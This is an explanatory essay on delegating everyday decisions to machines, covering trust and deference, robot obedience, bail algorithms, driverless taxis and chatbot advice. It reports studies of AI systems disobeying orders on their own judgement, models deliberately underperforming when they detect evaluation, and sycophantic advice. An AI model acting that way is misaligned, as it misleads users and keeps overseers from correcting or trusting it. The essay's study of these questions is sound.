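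In another example, Alice and Bob think alike and want the same things, but she has access to only three boxes, and he has those plus two better ones. The average gain per box is about 0.67 for her and 1.9 for him, so she could pay him a fee of 1 and still be better off. A machine that can phone every plumber in town has the same advantage over someone with time for two calls, even if it is no better at choosing between plumbers. Having more options can also do harm, since they may include manipulating people.

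Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every possible decision requires much more than handing over one kind. If the person and the system have identical aims, she must have what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, meaning that whenever she learns the system expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect the same. If their aims might differ, they must match almost perfectly once she knows what the system believes and wants. The proofs assume that both parties are ideal reasoners. Herrmann and colleagues admit this is rarely true, but they think less orderly systems would only make the problem harder.

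The requirement is strict because a system fails it by doing worse in just one type of decision. Someone can therefore have excellent reasons to let a machine book all her trains without having any reason to let it run her life.

### Deferring to better beliefs

Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference seems to go further. The EA Forum's *principle of epistemic deference* presents it as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because the superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

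If such a machine estimates that the walk to the station will take 25 minutes and it feels to you like 15, that feeling is a poor reason to leave later. You might have information the machine lacks, such as your plan to run. In that case, it makes sense to provide the information and see whether the estimate changes. If it stays at 25 minutes, you probably no longer have a reason to disagree.

Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency describes more exactly when common sense has nothing to add. A superintelligence is efficient if people can't predict which way it will be wrong. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* also applies the notion to a single person and a single domain, so a machine can be efficient relative to you without being efficient relative to an expert. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should never expect its estimate to be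 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate first.

The closest familiar case is the stock market. Share prices often look wrong in hindsight, but hardly anyone can reliably tell beforehand whether they are too high or too low. Someone who claims to be able to is probably mistaken, and Yudkowsky's view is that we should be at least as sceptical of someone who claims to see an efficient machine's bias.

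Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes an attempt to formalise a similar idea mathematically as the "principle of unpredictable errors". Roughly, an estimator that uses the same information to predict the error in its own estimate should predict zero. The update also discusses important drawbacks of this formalisation.

People can test whether a system is efficient as well as assume it. If they can predict which way it will be wrong, it isn't efficient relative to them, and they have good reason to correct it. The models tested on matched pairs fail this test because they tend to assume obstacles that aren't there. A user who knows this should check whether the lamp would fit in the car before following a model's advice to hire a van.

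A commenter on the Arbital page offers a short proof that every superintelligence is efficient. A superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and it is by definition better than people at predicting its own errors, so it would have no bias left that people could predict. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which could easily be false of a system with uneven abilities. Such a system might be excellent at predicting journey times but poor at noticing that it misjudges children's parties.

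Assuming efficiency too early is also risky, because someone who treats every odd decision as secretly clever can never discover that the machine is making mistakes. Arbital notes that even chess programs far stronger than any human aren't good enough for us to assume that every apparent mistake is brilliant, although an ordinary player should assume it. For Google Maps, another commenter suggests a 40% chance that a route that looks stupid really is stupid. A driver who knows the area would be right to ignore a fair number of these routes.

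Both ideas are about beliefs. Efficiency also covers the choice of plans, but that part of Arbital's definition includes the words "under its own preferences", so a plan can be excellent for the agent and bad for someone else. A chess program's best moves, for example, reduce its opponent's chances of winning.

In the delegation model, perfect knowledge reduces the caterer's variance to zero but does not change his bias. With a bias of 3, his average loss would be 9, the same as the host's, and with any larger bias she would do better than he would. Likewise, a machine may have no false beliefs and still grant a wish in a way nobody wanted, which Bostrom calls perverse instantiation.

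Common sense is a weak reason to override a machine on facts it is known to judge better, but a much stronger one when the objection is "that isn't what I wanted". It can be hard to tell which kind of objection applies. If an assistant books a table for five o'clock when everyone eats at eight, it may have done so because the kitchen closes early that day, or to fill the restaurant's quiet hours. The reason it gives is useful mainly if somebody can check it, for instance by phoning the restaurant.

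### When a system should depart from an order

People also give bad orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what a machine could gain by disobeying them. Their "robot" can be any autonomous system. It shares its owner's goal of satisfying her preferences, but only she knows what they are. In each round she gives an order, and the robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far, then takes the action that looks best by that estimate.

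The owner is "noisily rational", meaning she usually gives the best order but sometimes makes mistakes, and bigger mistakes are rarer than small ones. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. If one drink is worth 2 to her and another 0, she orders the better one about 73% of the time when β is 2 and about 88% of the time when β is 1.

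Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the extra value a robot produces, on average, over one that obeys every order. They prove that this advantage is never negative for an ideal robot with a correct model of its owner, and that such a robot should obey every order only if its owner never makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it follows fewer of her orders, until it follows only the ones that are best for her. An erratic owner eventually gains the most, but she has to wait longer because the robot learns less about what she wants from each order.

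The gain can disappear if the robot's model of its owner leaves something out. In simulations with ten features that could matter to the owner, a robot whose model lacked some of them could do worse than one that simply obeyed. It also disobeyed more often than it should have, because an order given for a reason it couldn't represent looked like a mistake.

For example, a woman might usually drink decaf in the evening. On six evenings out of 100, she asks for ordinary coffee by habit, when decaf would have been better for her by 2 points. On four others, she asks for ordinary coffee because she has a long drive ahead, and it is worth 5 points more to her than decaf. Compared with following her requests, a machine that always brings decaf gains 12 points and loses 20. A machine with information about her drives can bring ordinary coffee on those four evenings, so it gains the 12 points and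 loses nothing.

Including irrelevant features did much less harm than leaving out relevant ones. The robot became more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many possible reasons for an order rather than too few. They also tested a precaution in which the robot obeys the first ten orders even if it would otherwise refuse them. It then checks whether it would have refused each order if that were the only one it had seen. If it would have refused many of them, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This precaution removed much of the harm from missing features and did little harm when nothing was missing.

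They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The theorem is a strong argument against permanent blind obedience, but it assumes that the machine and its owner share a goal. If they don't, a machine that is good at working out what its owner wants may use that knowledge to pursue a different goal.

The robot in this model also can't ask questions. A machine that could ask "You normally have decaf at this hour, are you driving?" would avoid nearly all the losses on both sides. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly recommends that AI agents notice when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough in context to justify challenging it or asking a person to confirm it. Too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating, so the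 machine also needs the common sense to know which ones are worth asking.

### How anyone could tell that a judge is better

All of this assumes that somebody knows the delegate's variance, bias and rate of blunders. The obvious way to find out is to record both the person's and the machine's decisions, along with the results. The leftovers from fifty parties would be plenty to show that a caterer orders two portions too many.

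A tendency to blunder is much harder to detect. A caterer who blunders once in 1,000 parties has an 82% chance of getting through 200 without a blunder. To be 95% confident that his rate was below the break-even point of 1 in 1,250, the host would need to see about 3,740 parties in a row without one. No household will ever see that many. A company whose system makes decisions in a million homes could collect enough cases in a day, but only if it heard about the blunders, and it might have to start again after each major update.

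Learning by trial also becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* describes a person who repeatedly chooses whether to decide or delegate and learns from the results which works better. In early simulations, this led to the right policy. According to the extended paper, the method suits low-stakes, repeatable decisions better than one-off decisions with large consequences. For example, someone could try a machine's restaurant choices for a month before deciding whether to keep delegating them, but choosing a spouse doesn't allow for that kind of trial.

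Test results may not carry over to ordinary use either. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that advanced language models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated and deliberately do worse on the test. A model that behaves differently when observed could build a good record that doesn't apply to its unobserved decisions. Records of what happened when people overrode a system can help show who was right, but only if someone also checks the cases where nobody intervened.

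When the right answer is unknown, researchers can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. If the system puts Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage below 50%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

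Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring the board changed its score by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%). In another check, Leela recommended a move as its best, then cut its estimate of its own side's chance of winning from 68% to 0% after the move was played.

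A beginner can see that these pairs of evaluations are inconsistent, even though no beginner could say what the right evaluation is. That is encouraging for people who have to supervise a better judge. But the inconsistencies were rare in ordinary positions, and deliberately looking for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Letting the program search eight times as much reduced them only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. So a system can be superhuman on average and still occasionally make serious blunders, as in the last row of the caterer table.

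Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, was sometimes more likely to grant a defendant bail if they had committed more crimes. Everyday versions of the check are easy to write. A machine that orders food for eight guests should not order less when a ninth accepts, and a machine's advice about a quarrel should not change when the two people swap names.

A system can pass such consistency checks and still be wrong. A caterer who always orders two portions too many, for example, passes the guest test. The checks are good at exposing erratic errors and some blunders, but they can miss a steady bias entirely, and a bias in the machine's aims is likely to be steady.

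A newer proposal is to delegate only what someone can check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a task until each part has a result that can be verified, and agreeing before the work starts on how to verify it. This works well for software, where each part can have its own automatic test, but less well for a dinner party, where every dish may pass inspection and the meal still fail because all five dishes need the oven at seven. Somebody still has to judge the whole, and that judgement may be what requires common sense.

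In other methods, people and capable models work towards an answer together so that the person can be justifiably confident in it. These methods may work well for questions with steps that a person can follow. But a persuasive model could leave someone confident in a bad answer, and that confidence would feel much the same to them.

### Decisions worth keeping whatever the accuracy

Even if the machine were known to be more accurate, with no bias and no blunders, people might have reasons to keep some decisions. One reason is that they may like making them. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite experiments in which people valued control beyond anything it earned them. The delegation model subtracts this value from the benefit of delegating. If making the choice is worth 5 to the host, she should keep it unless the caterer would cut her average loss by more than 5.

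Some cases don't fit this treatment, because handing over the choice changes what is being chosen. If a man forgives his brother because a machine told him to, he hasn't quite forgiven him. A present that a friend chose badly may mean more than a perfect one chosen by software. The brother and the recipient wanted a particular person to decide, so better accuracy doesn't help.

Autonomy also matters when nobody else is involved. Someone who works out for herself whether to leave a job learns what she cares about, and she may need this knowledge for the next decision. A machine that could predict her considered view would give her the right answer without the thinking that normally produces it. But people have limited time, and choosing to delegate is also an exercise of autonomy. A woman who lets a machine pick her energy supplier to spend the evening with her children has not lost control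 of her life. The argument against delegating is strongest for decisions that shape what a person values and weak for most others.

The wish to decide for oneself is an even weaker reason to reject better judgement when a mistake would harm someone else. A father may have the right to plan his own holiday badly, but wanting to decide for himself is a poor reason to ignore a warning about his daughter's allergy from a more accurate judge.

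Accountability raises a different problem. Tomašev and colleagues stress that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work, and somebody has to answer for the outcome. They worry that responsibility will become diffuse when one AI agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third. If an assistant hires a cleaner through an agency's software, and the cleaner throws away a box of old letters, each party can blame another. Experiments cited by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof have found that people sometimes delegate so that they can blame someone else.

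This is a good argument for naming a responsible person beforehand, but it doesn't show that the person must make each decision. Employers answer for choices their staff make. To do so, employers need enough understanding to notice when something is going wrong and enough authority to stop it. A person who signs 300 decisions an hour without reading them has neither.

Tomašev and colleagues also recommend stricter control when a decision is hard to reverse. Drafting an email needs less supervision than sending it. Under the same rule, a machine could freely rearrange next week's meals but would need closer supervision before giving away the family dog. They also treat tasks judged by personal preference differently from tasks with an objective answer, because in the first kind a person has to keep saying what she wants as the work goes on.

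They are more hesitant about moral decisions. A fully autonomous agent would have to make some, and they say that people may never choose to allow this, since present agents severely lack the ability. That reason would no longer apply if agents became good enough at it. A family deciding whether to move a grandmother into a care home might then have a machine that weighed her interests better than any of them. The family would have good reason to listen to it, but she could still reasonably expect one of them to make the decision and explain it to her.

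## What has happened where everyday decisions were handed over

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same thing, such as how a student would do at college or whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts. People have since begun to let machines drive and give personal advice, but the results there are harder to interpret.

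### Formulas against experts

A tutor choosing students might read each application and form an impression, perhaps after talking to colleagues. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls this the clinical method. The mechanical method puts the same facts through a fixed procedure, such as adding up exam marks with set weights, so identical applications always get identical predictions.

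Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of studies that compared human judges with mechanical methods for predicting human health and behaviour. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the human judges were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither had a large advantage.

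Much of the formulas' advantage probably comes from consistency. A tutor may give more weight to an interview on Monday than on Friday, and such changes add errors unrelated to the applicants. The human judges also did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

A formula needs records of many similar cases with clear results. Such records exist for exam marks and prison releases, but nobody has them for consoling a neighbour. The studies therefore provide little evidence about situations that are new or that lack an agreed measure of success, and common sense matters most in many of them.

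### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which a person should plainly overrule a formula. The formula predicts, with 90% confidence, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but someone who knows him has just heard that he broke his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the records of his Fridays. Anyone with common sense can see that he will probably stay at home.

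But people often think they see a broken leg when there isn't one. Suppose the formula is right on 80 Fridays out of 100, and on five of the 20 when it would be wrong, a friend knows a decisive fact. If she overrides it only on those five, the score rises to 85. But suppose she also overrides it on 20 other Fridays because of a feeling about his mood that has no predictive value. She then spoils about 17 correct predictions and corrects about three wrong ones by luck. The score falls to about 71, lower than the 80 the formula would have scored without her.

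Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases a person chooses to override. When a formula is usually right, a vague doubt will seldom meet that standard, but clear evidence will, such as a plaster cast on the leg of someone predicted to go to the cinema.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In some places an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another offence, and recommends release or detention. The judge can ignore the recommendation, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happened when judges did. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data came from one American city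 and started in October 2016.

The researchers developed statistical tools to allow for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 90% is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the overrides were mistakes.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also reports that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on what set them apart is only suggestive, but it fits Meehl's example. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. For example, a judge might learn in court that a defendant's sister will drive him to every hearing, which is a bit like learning about the leg.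 Another judge might overreact to a shocking crime in that morning's newspaper, even though it has no bearing on the defendant.

Some overrides may also serve aims that the study doesn't measure, though this seems unlikely to explain overrides that are no better than random. For example, a judge may knowingly accept a slightly higher risk by releasing a man so that he can keep his job, and this would count against her in the study if he then missed court.

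A case from child protection is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the families, which apparently didn't fit the score.

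An algorithm can also change decisions without making anyone better informed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with the recommendation reducing the blame a judge would face for releasing someone, since the judge can point to the algorithm's advice if things go wrong.

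Fear of blame can also make people follow a machine's advice more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits shortly after the election. Making people answerable for a decision therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use the machine's advice more wisely.

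### People and machines deciding together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was fairly small, but Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

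The average includes tasks where people and AI together did better than either alone, and tasks where they did not. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI at the task also seem to have been better at judging when to trust it. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

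Having a person check a machine's everyday decisions will probably help if the machine is worse than the person, but once the machine is better, letting the person overrule any of its decisions may make the results worse. People working with a machine still usually did better than people working alone, so someone who can't hand the task over completely has good reason to use the machine's help.

The search covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library, so they mostly predate modern chatbots. A more recent study by the Oxford Internet Institute and its partners found a similar problem with language models. Nearly 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical symptoms and had to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. When researchers gave the models the full description, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time.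 People using the same models did so only about a third of the time, and did no better than people who used traditional methods such as a web search.

Some users left out important symptoms that a doctor would have known to ask about. The models contained medical knowledge but didn't get the facts they needed from users, who didn't know which facts those were. Newer models may generate better questions, but a model's high test score is still poor evidence of how well a person will decide with its help.

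### Fewer crashes and stranger mistakes

Driving can be judged by outcomes because crashes leave records. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

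Outsiders can check part of this, because companies must report such crashes to the federal regulator. The human figures are less certain, because police reports miss many minor crashes and the researchers had to correct for them. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars without automatic brakes. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat, but the average is a fair comparison for judging what happens when robot taxis replace the drivers now on the road.

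Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has warned against drawing conclusions about deaths too early. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would prove little. A fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human one. Koopman also argues that a good average doesn't excuse careless driving in a particular case.

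Some of Waymo's mistakes are peculiar. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and Waymo recalled it to correct the error. A human driver might have made the first mistake, but it's hard to imagine a second driver repeating it after just seeing the first crash.

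American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a video showed a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta driving round a stopped bus as children got off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first few months of the school year. Waymo issued a software recall in December, but the district reported more cases, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

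People make this mistake too. School transport officials estimate that Americans illegally pass stopped school buses around 40 million times a year. Austin's school police said that 98% of drivers who receive one ticket for it never receive a second. Waymo's cars share their software, so they kept making the mistake until engineers found a correction that worked. A correction that works reaches every car, whereas ticketing could not correct every human driver.

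A self-driving system can crash less often than human drivers and still make strange mistakes. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 injury crashes, 90 from ordinary causes such as speeding or looking at a phone and ten from misreading an unusual scene. A machine that never speeds or looks at a phone might have only nine crashes from ordinary causes but 20 from misreading unusual scenes, twice the human number. Its total would be 29, or 71% fewer than the human drivers had. Yet about two-thirds of its crashes would look absurd to a human driver, compared with a tenth of the human ones, so people who judged it by videos shared online could wrongly conclude that it drives badly.

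A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash figures, even though it put children in real danger. A low crash rate over tens of millions of miles is therefore good evidence about common dangers but weak evidence about rare, terrible ones. Those rare dangers can determine whether to delegate at all, as the caterer's peanut sauce did in the delegation model.

### People follow the advice

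A driverless car acts for its passenger, while a chatbot usually only gives advice, but the difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

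Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, while 59.5% of the control group had followed a suggestion about a hobby. People were a little more likely to follow advice on a problem when the model had their personal details (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). They didn't become noticeably more cautious as the stakes rose. Over 60% followed advice that another model had rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

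The advice was mostly harmless. Reviewers judged that 0.09% of the model's messages might contain harmful advice, and a filter stopped those messages from reaching anyone. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one. People followed the advice without adjusting much for how serious a mistake would be.

People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps those who were ready to make changes both acted on suggestions and felt better.

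This is weaker evidence against the advice than it may seem. A general well-being score can miss the benefits of a single conversation. If a model suggests a good way to ask for a pay rise, the person may be better paid without feeling measurably happier three weeks later. The trial also had no group that took its problem to a friend, so it can't show whether the model or a friend gives better advice. And it relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

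People don't accept all the advice they are given, however. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* reports experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett in which participants found human advisers more trustworthy than language models, yet the models persuaded them just as well about everyday moral dilemmas. Few people adopted the advice when the researchers gave bad justifications for it. Common sense offers some protection against an adviser who argues badly, but it may offer much less against one who argues well for what the person already wants to believe.

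### Advice that flatters

A visitor to a park with no bins hung a bag of rubbish on a tree and later asked whether this was wrong. According to The Decoder, the most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

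Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. Overall, the models approved of what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

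Models estimate everyday American norms well, so a model can probably predict that most people disapprove of rubbish in trees. If so, the model gave the visitor a worse answer than it could have, which in delegation terms is a bias.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

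Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement just as much. They also rated the flattering replies as better, said they were more likely to use the flattering model again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". Most apparently didn't notice the flattery, which common sense is meant to help people recognise.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison had no neutral model, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore show the difference between an approving adviser and a disapproving one, and some of that difference may come from the disapproving one making people feel too guilty. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was in the right, so a participant who became more confident wasn't necessarily mistaken. The other experiments partly avoid this problem because they used disputes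 in which the Reddit community had already decided that the person was in the wrong, although that judgement is still only the consensus of one American website.

Longer studies suggest that the effects can build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the flattering AI as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. Most people who could choose between response styles preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

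In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model every day for five days. One version of the model had access to earlier conversations, another to answers from a long questionnaire, and a third to neither. People's sense of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. But personalisation affected how they sought advice and what they disclosed. The study can't show how much of the change over the five days would have happened without the AI, because everyone talked to one.

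Myra Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". None of these studies lasted long enough to show that, but they do suggest that training on users' ratings will tend to preserve the flattery.

### Users who give up their own judgement

Experiments can't show how often people hand over personal decisions when no researcher has asked them to. *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

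Sharma and colleagues did not count a case just because someone deferred to the AI. They point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, but has GPS, has lost a skill without losing control of anything important. Their test is close to the considered standard, because it depends on whether people end up believing and doing what they would endorse.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the model might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 such cases a day. Personal matters were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with under 1% for software development.

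Some users repeatedly asked a model what to say to a romantic partner, and it wrote each message for them, complete with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Many seemed to send the messages unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Researchers found signs that users had acted against their values in about 0.018% of conversations, or one in 5,600.

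That is probably an underestimate, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. The classification is also rough. Another Claude model graded the conversations on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its grades were within one step of a human's. With only four steps, grades that are one step apart can still reflect considerable disagreement. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though the results do not make it look good.

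Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to conversations in general, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found in the laboratory. The worrying conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though different people may have started to leave feedback.

### How well common sense works as a safeguard

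| | Can people see the outcome? | Can they undo a mistake? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail with an algorithm's advice | Only for defendants the judge releases | A judge can change the order, but lost weeks in jail don't come back | The judge, who may point to the algorithm |
| Driverless taxis | Crashes, yes; near misses, often not | Engineers can correct the software, but not an injury | Mainly the company |
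| Personal advice from a chatbot | Seldom, and never the alternative | Often, if the person notices and apologises in time | Mostly the user |

Responsibility can be unclear even when a case looks simple. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they found no driver to ticket. Still, the company can be held responsible for a crash, while a chatbot's maker is seldom held responsible for a broken friendship, because a crash has a time, a place and usually a camera recording.

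Common sense works best as a safeguard when it supplies a specific fact that the machine lacks. The better bail judges seem to have used it this way, as did the call workers who saw scores that didn't fit the family. It works badly as a general feeling that the machine must be wrong. A sensible rule for anyone supervising a good system would be to name the missing fact before overriding the system. "He has broken his leg" would be enough to justify an override, while "something feels off" is at most a reason to look for a fact.

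A passenger's common sense is of little use in a driverless taxi because it comes too late. Someone who sees the car creep past a school bus can't brake in time, and may not have a brake within reach. The safeguard was other people's common sense, applied afterwards, when a school district counted the violations and regulators demanded a correction. This can work because the mistakes happen in public, but until the correction is made, children's safety depends partly on luck.

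Personal advice is the hardest case, since the only person checking it is usually the person whose judgement it may have changed. Unlike a judge reading a defendant's risk score, someone who asks a model about a quarrel is asking about her own conduct. A flattering answer that she was right makes it harder for her to notice that she was wrong, and the other person in the quarrel isn't there to object. A mutual friend could object, but people who grow used to the model may ask that friend less often.

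She can get a little of the friend's help by starting a new conversation, with no memory of the first, and describing the quarrel as though she were the other person. If she gets the answer "you did nothing wrong" both times, the model's approval is very weak evidence that she behaved well.
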